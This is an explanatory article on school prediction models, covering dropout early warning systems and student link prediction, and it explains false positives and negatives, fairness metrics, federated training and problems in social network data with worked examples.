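# Predictive models in schools: who is harmed by false positives and false negatives

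## What school prediction models do and how their errors reach students

Schools and colleges keep data about their students, such as grades, absences, disciplinary records, family income, clicks in the online course platform and posts in the class forum. Learning analytics means collecting and analysing such data to understand or improve learning. One branch estimates what students will do next, in one of two ways. Risk prediction scores each student's chance of failing a course, dropping out or not graduating on time. Link prediction scores the chance that any two students will start to interact.

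Schools already use risk prediction routinely, usually through early warning systems, which score students and flag some of them to staff. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) reports that 52% of respondents to a US Department of Education survey had some version of one by the 2014–15 school year. Normally only staff see the output. Montana's system, for instance, is meant to alert educators when a student warrants an intervention, and at which tier, as Clausen and colleagues describe in *Montana Early Warning System for Dropout Prevention*. Purdue University's Course Signals tool instead showed students their own result as a traffic-light colour on their screen, with green for a high chance of succeeding. *Contrasting Prediction Methods for Early Warning Systems at Undergraduate Level* (2016) counts it among the best-known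 systems of its type.

Link prediction starts from a social learning network, a graph whose points are students and whose links are their interactions, such as posting in the same forum thread. Hridi, Hoq and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Distributed Link Predictions Among Peers in Online Classrooms Using Federated Learning*, suggest that a teacher could use the predictions to identify students who are likely to stay on the margins and pair them with classmates, or to form balanced project groups. Mohammadiasl, Hosseinalipour and colleagues (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Link Formation Prediction in Social Learning Networks Using Graph Neural Networks*, suggest similar uses. These uses are proposals. Hridi and colleagues worked from past forum records and left for future work the question of whether predicted links are related to how much students learn.

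### From old records to a flag

Developers of a risk model must first decide what counts as failure, and their definitions differ. Hutt, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating fairness and generalizability in models predicting on-time graduation from college applications*, predicted graduation within four years. Anderson, Boodhwani and Baker, in *Assessing the Fairness of Graduation Predictions*, allowed six. Brookings' *Using AI to predict student success in higher education* defines success as earning a bachelor's degree within eight years of leaving high school. At the public college in Ontario, Canada, that McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) studied in *Fairness Theatre*, students succeed if they complete the programme within its allowable period. Everyone else counts as unsuccessful, including students who ran out of money or transferred to another institution. If a model flags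 a student at this college who later transfers, its prediction is therefore scored as correct.

The next step is to collect records of past students, because a model can only learn from students whose outcome is already known. Wisconsin's model for the eighth-graders of 2020–21 was trained on pupils who had been in eighth grade between 2011 and 2016. The Ontario researchers cut fifteen years of data down to 168,550 records of students in their first semester. They kept 46 features, nearly all of which the college knows on the day a student enrols, such as programme, high-school grades, English scores, age, gender and part of the postal code. The college could not inspect the prediction software it had bought from a vendor, so the researchers built a replica. They trained it on half of the records, used a quarter to adjust the scores, and tested it on the last quarter, which they had held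 back.

Training produces a formula that takes a new student's features and returns a number between 0 and 1. The number is roughly the share of similar past students who failed, or who succeeded, since many systems score success. Perdomo and colleagues suggest thinking of the whole process as a sorting procedure in which the system ranks students by risk and someone then sets a cutoff.

A student whose score falls on the wrong side of the cut-off gets a flag. Statistics alone cannot determine where the cut-off should be. In Ontario, the researchers' cut-offs flagged between about 8% and 25% of students, depending on the group, which they consider about what advisers can handle. Link prediction models also have a cut-off. Mohammadiasl and colleagues set theirs at 0.5, so any pair of students with a higher score counts as a predicted link.

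School staff then have to act on the prediction. McConvey and colleagues describe an adviser who finds forty students flagged on her dashboard in the first weeks of term and spends the next month arranging meetings, tutoring and financial-aid counselling for them. Students without a flag hear nothing from her. In Wisconsin the step from flag to action was much vaguer. The state recommended that schools look at high-risk pupils first, but according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) it issued no prescriptive guidelines on how to act on the scores.

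A course-level model has very little data at the start of a semester, and by the end, when it can be quite accurate, it is too late to help the students. *Contrasting Prediction Methods* describes the task as balancing early prediction against accuracy. The Ontario model is at the early extreme, since it scores people before they have handed in any assignments.

### One school, four outcomes

In a hypothetical school of 1,000 students, 100 will not graduate on time. The model flags 150 students and is right about 60 of them. The other 90 are false positives, and the 40 students it misses are false negatives.

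| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will not graduate on time | 60 (true positives) | 40 (false negatives) | 100 |
| Will graduate on time | 90 (false positives) | 810 (true negatives) | 900 |
| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

The 90 false positives are students the model flags who would have graduated anyway. The 40 false negatives are students who fail without ever being flagged.

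The rates in this table are easy to mix up because they divide by different things. The base rate is how common the outcome is, here 100 in 1,000, or 10%. The true positive rate is the share of real cases that the model catches, here 60 out of 100, or 60%. The false positive rate is the share of non-cases that the model wrongly flags, here 90 out of 900, or 10%. Precision is the share of flags that are right, here 60 out of 150, or 40%. So "a false positive rate of 10%" and "60% of the flags are wrong" both describe the same 90 students. A reader who sees only the 10% will probably think the flags are much more reliable than they are.

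Accuracy, the share of all predictions that are right, is (60 + 810) / 1,000, or 87%. A school that flagged nobody would have a higher accuracy, 90%, because it would be right about 900 students. Accuracy becomes more misleading as the outcome gets rarer, and links between students are very rare. In one of the online courses that Mohammadiasl and colleagues used, on Shakespeare, 677 students formed 4,702 links, so only about 2% of the 228,826 possible pairs interacted. A program that always predicted "no link" would be 98% accurate. The researchers reject accuracy as a measure for this reason.

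Accuracy also doesn't show which mistakes a model makes. Suppose a different model gave the same school 40 false alarms and 90 missed students. Its accuracy would again be 87%, but it would have identified only 10 of the 100 students it was meant to identify. In *Who Gets the Benefit of the Doubt?*, Jeong, Wu and colleagues trained models on real data to predict pupils' maths performance. The models had practically the same accuracy for two racial groupings but erred in opposite directions.

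The original model is still useful. A flagged student at the imaginary school has a 40% chance of not graduating on time, compared with 4.7% (40 out of 850) for a student without a flag. A flag can be this informative and still be wrong more often than right because only one student in ten fails to graduate on time.

Moving the cut-off reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Suppose the school doubles its list to 300 and catches 80 of the 100. Missed students fall from 40 to 20, false alarms rise from 90 to 220, and precision drops to 27%. Because every cut-off gives a different pair of error rates, researchers often report the AUC, which doesn't depend on a cut-off. It is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen real case above a randomly chosen non-case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC measures how well the model ranks students, but not how many students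 a school's chosen cut-off misclassifies.

### Comparing groups

The same rates, worked out separately for each race, gender, class or school, give the usual measures of fairness.

- **Calibration** holds if students with the same score have the outcome equally often, whatever their group. If a score of 0.3 goes with failure 30% of the time for girls and 50% of the time for boys, the score is not calibrated.
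- **Equal opportunity** holds if the true positive rate is the same in every group, so that a student who is going to fail has the same chance of getting a flag wherever he or she belongs.
- **Equalized odds** asks for that and for equal false positive rates as well.
- **Statistical parity** ignores the real outcomes and only asks whether the model flags the same share of each group.

Groups can be classrooms as well as demographic categories. Hridi and colleagues ask whether a link that really forms is as likely to be predicted in one class as in another.

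It would be nice to have all four at once. Usually one can't, and a second imaginary school shows why. It also has 1,000 students, but 300 of them will not graduate on time. Give it a model with exactly the error rates of the first school's, 60% and 10%, so that equalized odds holds between the two. The model now catches 180 students and raises 70 false alarms (10% of 700), which makes 250 flags with a precision of 72%. Statistical parity has failed, with 25% of students flagged here and 15% there. The flag has also stopped meaning the same thing in both places, since it goes with a 72% chance of failure at one school and 40% at the other. If *b* is the base rate, then

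precision = (TPR × *b*) / (TPR × *b* + FPR × (1 − *b*)),

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. With both of those fixed, precision has to move whenever *b* does. McConvey and colleagues cite a proof of the general result: when base rates differ, no method can deliver calibration, equalized odds and statistical parity together. Real base rates differ a lot. About 10% of Wisconsin's high-school students don't graduate on time, while at the university in the southern United States that Anderson and colleagues studied, 54% of entrants had not graduated after six years.

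### Two meanings of "positive"

In the tables above, "positive" means "predicted to fail", but many researchers use it to mean "predicted to succeed", which swaps false positives and false negatives. Anderson and colleagues define a false positive as a student who is not on track to graduate but whom the model expects to graduate. In the tables above, that is a missed student. Jeong and colleagues predict whether a pupil will land in the top half in maths, so their false positives are pupils who are predicted to land there but don't. Inside Higher Ed reports that most student-success algorithms have higher "false negative rates" for racially minoritized students, meaning that the algorithms more often predict failure for students in these groups who go on to earn a degree, which the tables above would count as false alarms. McConvey and colleagues also count predicted success as positive,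 and advise readers used to the opposite convention to swap the terms.

From here on, "positive" means the outcome the school is worried about, so a false positive is a false alarm and a false negative is a missed student. Results from studies that use the opposite convention have been converted to match. The exception is link prediction, where neither outcome is a failure. There, "positive" means that a link forms, a false link is one that was predicted but never forms, and a missed link is one that forms but was not predicted.

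The Ontario replica predicts success, so subtracting its published rates from 1 gives the shares of students it flagged. For domestic students, its true positive rate is 0.921, so it wrongly flagged 7.9% of those who succeeded. Its false positive rate is 0.438, so it caught only 56.2% of those who did not succeed. These error rates are close to those of the first imaginary school, but the replica's precision is about twice as high. The published figures imply that about a third of the domestic students did not complete, and so that nearly 80% of the flags were right. The replica's AUC over all students was 0.86, which most people would call good, but it missed 43.8% of the domestic students who did not succeed.

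Equal opportunity depends on whether success or failure is labeled positive, but the AUC and equalized odds do not. Equalized odds requires both the false positive and false negative rates to match across groups, and switching the labels only swaps the two rates. If success is positive, equal opportunity requires successful students in every group to have the same chance of a correct prediction, which means equal false alarm rates. If failure is positive, it requires failing students in every group to have the same chance of being flagged. A college's model could pass one version of equal opportunity and badly fail the other.

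### Which mistake does the harm

Anderson and colleagues chose their fairness measures by asking what advisers would do with the predictions. At their university, a false positive would probably lead to an extra conversation with an adviser and an offer of help, which they think does the student little harm. A false negative may leave a student with no help at all, so they track both errors but worry much more about false negatives. Their reasoning seems right to me when a flag brings free and welcome help, though such help is seldom free to provide.

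Meeting a student who didn't need help uses up some of an adviser's limited time. In the imaginary school, the list has 150 places and 100 students will fail. Each false alarm takes a place that a failing student could have had, so the number of missed students is always the number of false alarms minus 50 (here, 90 − 50 = 40). Replacing one false alarm with a real case lowers both numbers by one. If staff can see only 75 of the 150 students, and take them in no particular order, they will meet about 30 of the 100 who are heading for failure, and the other 70 will get no help. Starting with the highest risk scores would do better, provided that the scores sort students well.

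McConvey and colleagues' story about an adviser includes two composite students, based on earlier fieldwork and on group patterns in the data. One is nineteen and the first in her family to go to college. The model flags her as at risk largely because of her postal code, her funding source and her parents' education, but she is managing well. The flag takes up one of the adviser's slots, and she takes it as a judgement that she doesn't belong. The other is an international student who is struggling with coursework in his third language. The model scores him as a likely success because most past international students completed their studies, and the adviser first hears of him when he fails to register for the winter term.

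False positives become the more harmful error when a flag takes something away from a student. Jeong and colleagues consider maths tracking, where schools sort pupils into faster and slower classes. A pupil wrongly predicted to do poorly may lose a place in the advanced class, and because maths is cumulative, the loss carries forward into later years. College course placement works in a similar way. *Performance metrics*, an analysis from Arkansas, examines which grade-average cut-offs would place more students accurately in college-level courses. If the cut-off is too high, students who would have passed have to take a lower course, and if it is too low, others fail a course they weren't ready for. If a school passed its list of at-risk students to the police, missed students would lose nothing, but every student flagged by mistake would come under suspicion.

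If missing a student who would fail does harm *m* and a false alarm does harm *f*, measured in the same units, then flagging a student whose risk of failing is *p* avoids an expected harm of *p* × *m* and adds an expected harm of (1 − *p*) × *f*. The school should therefore flag the student when *p* is greater than *f* / (*f* + *m*). If missing someone is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the school should flag everybody with a risk above 10%. If a false alarm is three times as bad as a miss, it should wait until the risk is above 75%. The same model therefore needs a different cut-off for each use, and one chosen for tutoring is a poor one for tracking. The formula only works if the scores are calibrated, and it ignores the limit on places. The Ontario replica's cut-off was about 0.5, which treats the two errors as equally bad, although McConvey and colleagues regard missing a struggling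 student as the more insidious one. A lower cut-off would have caught more of these students, but it would also have produced more flags than the advisers could follow up.

Error counts don't fully capture stigma, because it can also affect students who are flagged correctly. *Beyond "Fairness"* (2021) argues that dropout prediction reproduces structural injustice however accurate it becomes, because it continues an older habit of treating "the dropout" as a type of person. If that is right, a more accurate model would wrongly label fewer students but would not change the label itself. The harm would then depend a lot on whether the student, the teacher or anyone else sees the flag.

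Errors in link prediction can harm students by misleading teachers about them. If a model predicts a link that never forms, a teacher may think an isolated student will soon connect with others and not step in to help him. If it misses a link, a student who is about to find her own study partners can look isolated, and the teacher may arrange a pairing she doesn't need.

These errors are also harder to count once a school acts on its predictions. If a flagged student gets good tutoring and graduates because of it, the records show a false alarm. Perdomo and colleagues say that a high-risk prediction ought to be a "self-negating" prophecy, and the better a school is at helping students, the less accurate its model will appear. The Ontario college had run early warning tools and support programmes for years, but kept no record that the researchers could use of who had received help. Some of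 its successful students probably succeeded because they were flagged and then helped. The table with 60, 90, 40 and 810 in it describes a school that does not act on its predictions.

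## How a model predicts which students will work together

A risk model can take its outcomes from the registrar's graduation records, but no office records which students worked together. Researchers who want to predict these links therefore have to define a link first, and much of what their models learn depends on that definition.

### What counts as a link

Most of the research uses forum logs from four large online courses in machine learning, algorithms, Shakespeare and English composition. Sahay, Nicoll and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Learning Interactions in Social Learning Networks*, analysed these logs together with two Python courses at Purdue University. They link two students who post in the same thread during the same period, and the link stays for the rest of the course. Hridi and colleagues use nearly the same rule. Mohammadiasl and colleagues count an interaction when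 a student posts an answer or a follow-up question to someone's initial post.

Any such rule is somewhat arbitrary, as Sahay and colleagues acknowledge. People on a social media site choose their friends explicitly, but a link in a course is supposed to mean that two students shared knowledge, which a forum log doesn't show directly. Linking students who post in the same thread can create false links and miss real ones. If 50 students introduce themselves in a welcome thread on the first day, the rule creates 1,225 links, although most of the 50 may never have read each other's posts. The rule also creates no link between two students who study together every evening but never post.

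Before building the network, Sahay and colleagues also removed instructors, anonymous posts, activity from before the course began, and enrolled students who never used the forum. They think this last group would be better served by "more traditional intervention". Excluding these students is reasonable, since a model has no forum activity to use for them, but they are the students a teacher would most like to find.

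Classrooms where students meet in person leave no log, so Wong and Sahay (2026), in *A Federated Learning Approach for Link Prediction in Social Learning Networks*, surveyed an 87-student introduction to computer engineering at the University of California San Diego. Each week every student worked through a lab assignment with a new, randomly assigned partner. Afterwards the partners answered six questions on a scale from 1 to 10, such as how much the interaction had helped them understand the material and how equally they had both contributed. Wong and Sahay coded ratings of 6 to 10 as a link, and both ratings of 1 to 5 and pairs who had never worked together as no link. A link in this class means that an assigned partnership went well, but they train the same model on the online courses, where a link means that two people wrote in the same place.

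### Six numbers for each pair

Instead of the network itself, many link models use a short list of numbers, called features, that describe each pair of students. Hridi and colleagues use the same six features as Wong and Sahay. A network of five students is enough to show how these features work.

Student A knows C and D, student B knows C and E, and student C knows only A and B. A and B don't know each other yet, and the model has to estimate whether they will form a link. A student's neighbours are the people he or she already has links with, so A and B have one neighbour in common (C) and three in total (C, D and E).

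| Feature | Calculation | A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard coefficient | shared neighbours ÷ all different neighbours of the two | 1/3 |
| Adamic-Adar index | 1 ÷ log(number of links) for each shared neighbour, added up | 1/ln 2 ≈ 1.44 |
| Resource allocation index | 1 ÷ number of links for each shared neighbour, added up | 1/2 |
| Preferential attachment score | first student's links × second student's links | 2 × 2 = 4 |
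| Cosine similarity | shared neighbours ÷ √(first student's links × second student's links) | 1/√4 = 1/2 |
| Dice coefficient | 2 × shared neighbours ÷ (first student's links + second student's links) | 2/4 = 1/2 |

Now suppose C is a very active student with 20 links instead of 2. Jaccard, cosine and Dice stay the same, because they depend only on whom A and B know. Resource allocation falls from 1/2 to 1/20 and Adamic-Adar from 1.44 to 0.33. In these two features, a shared contact who talks to many people counts as weaker evidence that A and B will work together than one who talks to few.

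Preferential attachment ignores shared neighbours and gives more active students higher scores. A and E have no neighbour in common, so they score zero on the other five features, but they score 2 × 1 = 2 on this one. The Dice coefficient equals 2J / (1 + J), where J is the Jaccard coefficient, so the two always rank pairs in the same order.

The six features describe only each student's position in the network. Hridi and colleagues had no demographic information. Sahay and colleagues also measured how many topics two students had both written about, and found that this was less useful than the network for predicting who would form a link.

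The most influential features vary by course. In all four online courses, resource allocation was one of the top two. In the fifth course that Hridi and colleagues used, an ordinary university class in software development, resource allocation was the least influential feature, and preferential attachment and cosine similarity were the most influential. They attribute this difference to how students meet: online students get to know people through shared contacts, while students on a campus form groups face to face.

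In the online courses, part of the result may come from how a link is defined. If five students post in one thread at about the same time, the thread produces ten links, and each of the ten pairs has the other three students as shared neighbours. This must account for at least some of the gap in the machine learning course, where Sahay and colleagues found an average resource allocation index of 0.28 for pairs with a link and 0.0085 for pairs without one.

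### Pooled, federated and personalised training

Hridi and colleagues trained the same type of neural network in several ways on their five courses. The simplest is **pooled training**, in which one computer fits a single model to the pairs from every class. This requires sharing student records across classes, which privacy law often restricts.

**Federated training** avoids the handover. A central server sends the same starting model to every class. Each class trains the model on its own pairs and returns only the new parameters, the numbers inside the model. The server averages them, sends the average back, and the cycle starts again, for 30 rounds in this study. The average is weighted by the amount of data:

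new shared parameters = Σ (pairs in class *i* ÷ pairs in all classes) × parameters from class *i*.

With the pair counts that Hridi and colleagues report, the machine learning course gets 48% of the weight and the campus software course gets 1.2%, so the shared model hardly reflects the campus students' habits.

**Personalised federated training** tries to fix this by letting each class adapt the shared model. Hridi and colleagues tried three versions:

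- In the simplest, each class takes the finished shared model and trains it for one more pass through its own data. More passes tend to make the model forget what it learned from the other classes.
- The second changes the goal of the shared training. The classes train the model to do well after a further step of local training, instead of training it to do well as it stands.
- The third, FedALA, changes what happens when a class receives the shared model. The class doesn't overwrite its own model but blends the two, and it learns a weight between 0 and 1 for each parameter in the top layers. A weight of 0 keeps the class's own value and a weight of 1 takes the shared one. The lower layers, which hold more general patterns, come straight from the shared model.

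FedALA did best overall. These are the AUCs:

| Course | Pooled | Federated | FedALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| English composition | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Shakespeare | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Machine learning | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Campus software course | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.77 |

About nine-tenths of FedALA's total gain over pooled training comes from the campus course. For the online courses the three methods are practically tied, so federated training keeps records apart there with little loss in performance. The campus gain is large, but the researchers measured it on only about 380 pairs, a fifth of the course's 1,910.

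Wong and Sahay used federated training without personalisation to combine the four online courses with their in-person class. Their model reached an AUC of 0.71 for the in-person class when it trained with all four online courses and 0.78 when it trained with only the two technical ones, so a smaller, more similar set of courses worked better. They compared their neural network with logistic regression, a much simpler method that adds up weighted features. In the federation of online courses, the two had AUCs of 0.9287 and 0.9285 for the algorithms course, and their accuracy was the same to four decimal places. Given the six features, the choice of model seems to matter little.

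### The graph neural network and its weight of 20

Mohammadiasl and colleagues drop the six features and have the model learn a description of each student instead. Their graph neural network starts by giving every student 16 numbers, which have no meaning at first. The first layer averages each student's numbers with those of the student's neighbours, multiplies the result by trained weights, and sets negative values to zero. The second layer repeats these steps with the new numbers, so each student's description also depends on the neighbours' neighbours.

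To score a pair, the model multiplies each of one student's final numbers by the other student's matching number, adds up the products, and converts the total to a value between 0 and 1. Two students get a high score if their numbers are large in the same positions. Training adjusts the starting numbers and the weights until linked pairs tend to score high and other pairs low.

Because links are so rare, a model that gave every pair a low score would have little reason to change. The researchers therefore multiply the penalty for missing a real link by 20. If *s* is the total before squeezing, the penalties are

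20 × log(1 + e^(−*s*)) for a pair with a link, and log(1 + e^*s*) for a pair without one.

When *s* is −2, the score is 0.12, and if the pair does form a link, the penalty is 20 × 2.13, or about 42.5. The penalty for the opposite mistake, a score of 0.88 for a pair that never forms a link, is only 2.13. Mohammadiasl and colleagues tried different weights to find the one that minimised missed links, and chose 20 for all four courses.

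A weight of 20 amounts to treating a missed link as 20 times as bad as a false one. The rule for choosing a cut-off, *f* / (*f* + *m*), then gives 1/21, so a link is worth predicting when its chance is above about 5%. The weighting shifts the scores to match. If the training pairs come in the same proportions as the pairs in the class, a score of 0.5 means a chance of roughly 5%, not 50%. The AUC doesn't show this shift because it only measures ranking. A teacher who took 0.5 as even odds would expect far too many students to find partners on their own.

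The number 20 is a technical choice, and nobody has shown that a missed link does 20 times as much harm to a student as a false one. The model learned which students post in the same threads, and nothing in the logs shows whether posting together did those students any good. Sahay and colleagues therefore seem too generous when they argue that a false link from an accurate model can serve as a recommendation because the two students would probably benefit from working together.

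The graph neural network can also train on several classes at once by treating them as one large network, which generally improved its predictions. Near the end of the Shakespeare course, the model from Mohammadiasl and colleagues had an AUC of 0.88 when it trained on that course alone and 0.94 when it trained on all four. The paper concludes that merging classes helps most early in a course, when links are scarce, but it reports larger gains in all four courses when 90% of the course had passed than when 25% had. For Shakespeare, the gain in AUC rose from 0.02 to 0.06.

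### Lab partners and the timetable

No training method can make up for the data missing from the in-person class. In nine weeks of labs, the 87 students form only about 400 of 3,741 possible partnerships. More than nine in ten of the pairs coded as "no link" therefore never worked together, and their zeros don't show whether they would have got on. A pair who spent a whole lab together and rated it 5 out of 10 gets the same code as a pair who have never met.

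Wong, Irwandy and Sahay (2026), in *A Time Evolving Link Prediction Framework in Social Learning Networks*, describe what appears to be the same course, with an enrolment of 86. Ratings were concentrated at 9 and 10, so few partnerships can have scored low enough to count as "no link". Students got partners only from their own lab section, and by the end of the course the network had split into three clusters, one for each section.

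Together these facts mean that a link in this class mostly records who was in which lab. If A and B have both worked with C, all three are in the same section, so A and B have a fair chance of being partners later. The shared-neighbour features capture this pattern. By a rough calculation, if the three sections were the same size, a program that knew only each student's section would reach an AUC of about 0.87 over all pairs, higher than the 0.71 to 0.78 that Wong and Sahay report. Partners within a section were random, so no information about the students could predict who would meet next. A more useful test would use only pairs who worked together and check whether a model can predict their ratings.

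Wong and colleagues kept the ratings as numbers in one version of their graph neural network. Trained on eight weeks of data, it reached an AUC of 0.80, compared with 0.62 for a version that used only links and non-links. The ratings may therefore contain information beyond the timetable. But the final test covered a single week, in which 86 students can form only 43 partnerships. Neither version did better than guessing for the first four weeks, and the predictions became useful only when the course was nearly over.

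### Simulated time and missing pairs

Predicting a future link requires knowing when links formed. Hridi and colleagues had dates for the campus course, so they used the network at week 10 to predict links in weeks 11 to 14. For the four online courses they had no explicit timeline, so they simulated one. They picked a random 20% of the pairs, deleted any link within each pair, and treated the deleted links as ones that would form later.

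Real links don't form at random, and this shortcut probably makes the task easier. In the thread with five students, the researchers might delete the link between two of them. Each of the other three is still a shared neighbour if both of his or her links to the pair survive, which happens 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8). On average, the two students still have about two shared neighbours from the conversation that the deletion was meant to remove. A teacher in week 3 has no links from conversations in week 8.

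The choice of pairs also matters. The algorithms course had 2,080 students in this dataset, who could form about 2.16 million pairs, but the researchers scored only 36,390 of them, fewer than 2%. They describe these as the pairs whose interactions were recorded, although 85% of them have no link. The other 15% are linked, compared with only 0.25% of all possible pairs, so links are about 60 times as common in the test as in the course.

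This changes how often a predicted link is right. For a model that catches 80% of links and wrongly marks 3% of the other pairs, 82% of predicted links would be right among the scored pairs, but only about 6% would be right across the whole course if the error rates stayed the same. The 6% is probably too low, because many of the pairs left out are students who never came near each other, and a model should find them easy to rule out. But a teacher using the model on a whole class would have to run it on all the pairs, and the test doesn't measure how accurate it would be on them.

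### One course, four sets of numbers

The four online courses appear in paper after paper, which ought to make the results easy to compare. They aren't. The Shakespeare course shows why:

| | Students | Links | AUC, convolutional network | AUC, graph neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sahay and colleagues | 958 | not comparable | 0.98 | 0.999 |
| Hridi and colleagues | 1,296 | 3,753 | 0.84 (pooled) | – |
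| Mohammadiasl and colleagues | 677 | 4,702 | 0.60–0.67 | 0.86–0.89 (course alone) |
| Wong and Sahay | 677 | 4,702 | 0.91 (federated) | 0.72 (federated) |

Hridi and colleagues used a convolutional network for all their training methods. On this one course, its performance ranges from barely useful to nearly perfect. The graph neural network beats it in two of the papers and does much worse in another. Some variation is expected because the researchers trained and tested in different ways, but the gap is so wide that an AUC from one paper is weak evidence of which method is better.

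The counts differ too, even though Sahay and colleagues and Mohammadiasl and colleagues both report 7,484 posts. In all four online courses, the link counts of Hridi and colleagues are almost exactly 80% of those in the two 2026 papers, probably because a random 20% of links were deleted, though setting aside 20% of pairs for testing would give the same result. The student counts are harder to explain. Hridi and colleagues list 6,446 students in the machine learning course, but Sahay and colleagues counted only 4,263 users on its forum. Sahay and colleagues also report 17,000 "learner pairs" for a Purdue course with 115 users, who can form at most 6,555 distinct pairs, so that column must count something else.

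These differences matter because the features depend on the counts. The average Shakespeare student has about 14 neighbours if there are 677 students and 4,702 links, but about 6 if there are 1,296 students and 3,753 links. A teacher would get quite different impressions of how connected the class was.

### Friend surveys, diaries, sensors and Facebook

A forum log is only one way to find out which students have ties to each other, and a French study shows how much the results depend on the method. In *Contact Patterns in a High School*, Mastrandrea, Fournet and Barrat (2015) measured the ties among students at a school in Marseille in four ways during the same week in December 2013. The 379 students were in nine classes that prepare for the entrance exams of elite colleges. All participants were at least 18, so they were closer in age to undergraduates than to most school pupils.

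| Method | Students who took part | Pairs with a tie |
|---|---|---|
| Wearable sensors, one week | 327 | 5,818 |
| Contact diary, one day | 120 | 348 |
| Friend survey | 135 | 413 |
| Facebook | 17 (whose lists covered 156 students) | 1,437 |

The sensors, worn on the students' chests, registered a contact when two students faced each other within about a metre and a half. Three-quarters of these contacts lasted less than a minute. In the diaries, students listed whom they had met that day and for roughly how long. For the 109 students with both kinds of data, the sensors recorded 488 pairs in contact and the diaries recorded 287, but only 202 pairs appeared in both.

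Students mostly forgot the short contacts, leaving out 68% of those that added up to less than five minutes and none that added up to more than an hour. In 158 of the 287 pairs, only one of the two students mentioned the contact. The sensors also missed 27 pairs who, according to the diaries, had spent over an hour together.

When at least one student in a pair named the other as a friend, the sensors recorded at least one contact between them during the week in 86% of cases, but only 28% of the pairs in contact were friends. Pairs who both named each other spent an average of about an hour face to face that week, compared with 16 minutes when only one named the other and 3 minutes when neither did. Facebook was a poor substitute for asking students about their friendships, since those who were friends on Facebook but not in the survey spent about 6 minutes together.

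The methods agree much better about classes than about individuals. When Mastrandrea and colleagues calculated how densely each class was connected to itself and to every other class, the similarity to the sensor data was 97% for the diaries and 95% for the friend survey. The timetable also contributes to this agreement, since more than 92% of contacts took place within a class. A school that wants to know which classes mix can probably use any of these methods. Link prediction, however, is about particular pairs, and the methods disagree on most of those ties. None of the four records whether two students studied together, which a teacher forming project groups would want to know.

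### Absent pupils and capped friend lists

Some students are always missing from such data, which also leaves gaps in their classmates' records. The French sensors registered contacts only between students who wore them. Because 327 of 379 students took part, the study could observe 74% of all possible pairs. Only 135 students answered the friend survey, and pairs among them make up 13% of all possible pairs. The missing data was also concentrated in certain classes. Two of the nine classes returned no diaries, and another returned only one.

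*Age-specific social mixing of school-aged children in a US setting*, a study of eight schools around Pittsburgh, reports that 56.7% of the 2,337 enrolled pupils completed a contact survey and 78.5% wore sensors. It also found that younger pupils were over-represented among sensor wearers and under-represented among survey respondents, so the method a school chooses partly determines which pupils' ties the school will see.

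In the network of five students, one missing person can change a prediction. If C is off sick on the day of the survey and drops out of the data, A and B no longer share a neighbour. Their Jaccard coefficient falls from 1/3 to 0, their resource allocation index from 1/2 to 0, and their preferential attachment score from 4 to 1. The model will now rate them as an unlikely pair, though nothing about them has changed. Mastrandrea and colleagues found that students who skipped the diaries and surveys had much the same contact patterns as those who filled them in. This suggests that the students who answered were typical in this respect, but it doesn't restore the missing links, and it doesn't cover the 52 students who never wore a sensor.

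Many friend surveys also limit how many friends a student may name. *How Many Friends Do You Have?* traces this practice to Add Health, a large American study of adolescents. It shows, with data from Add Health and an experiment in rural Nepal, that the limit biases estimates of how much friends influence each other. It attributes the bias to mismeasured peer groups, which leave out friends who didn't fit on the list. Thomas (2010), in *Censoring Outdegree Compromises Inferences of Social Network Peer Effects and Autocorrelation*, studied the same problem for influence that spreads through a network over time.

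Both works study influence, but a limit on how many friends students can name would also damage a link prediction model. In the French survey, 135 students named other respondents 689 times, or about five times each, so a limit of five would have cut many lists short. Under that limit, if a school counts only the names on each student's own list, two students with ten friends each would have a preferential attachment score of 25 instead of 100. The friendships left off the lists would enter the training data as "no link", and the model would learn that such pairs don't form ties. Students who come sixth or seventh on several lists would lose most, because they would look isolated in the data even though they have friends.

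The limit also shortens other students' lists, which are the best information a survey offers about a student's contacts. In the French diaries, the number of classmates who listed a student had a correlation of 0.4 with the number the sensors recorded. The number of classmates the student listed was unrelated to the sensor count.

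## Which classes and students have their links predicted wrongly

The AUC measures how well a model ranks pairs of students, but a teacher reading a list of predicted links also needs to know how many real links the list leaves out. Hridi and colleagues published the true and false positive rates for each of their five courses.

### The campus class and the online courses

The first number in each cell is the true positive rate and the second is the false positive rate.

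| Course | Students | Pooled | Federated | Personalised (FedALA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | 2,080 | 83% / 3% | 81% / 5% | 84% / 3% |
| English composition | 1,707 | 72% / 4% | 76% / 5% | 74% / 4% |
| Shakespeare | 1,296 | 72% / 5% | 77% / 7% | 68% / 4% |
| Machine learning | 6,446 | 81% / 10% | 71% / 8% | 85% / 11% |
| Campus software course | 366 | 28% / 2% | 37% / 3% | 68% / 5% |

The pooled model caught 83% of the links in the algorithms course and 28% in the campus course, a gap of 55 points. Plain federated averaging narrowed the gap between the best and worst class to 44 points, and personalised training narrowed it to 17.

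For the campus course, the percentages are based on only about 382 test pairs. If links were as common in these pairs as in all 1,910 scored pairs, about 117 had a link and 265 did not.

| Campus course | Links caught | Links missed | False links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 33 | 84 | 5 |
| Federated | 43 | 74 | 8 |
| Personalised | 80 | 37 | 13 |

The pooled model predicted about 38 links in a test where 117 existed. About 33 of the 38 were correct, so a teacher who checked only the predicted links would have found little wrong with the model. Personalised training recovered 47 of the 84 missed links, raising the share of links found from 28% to 68%. With so few links in the test, chance alone could move the 68% by about eight points either way. That is far too little to explain the rise, but it makes the exact size of the remaining gap uncertain.

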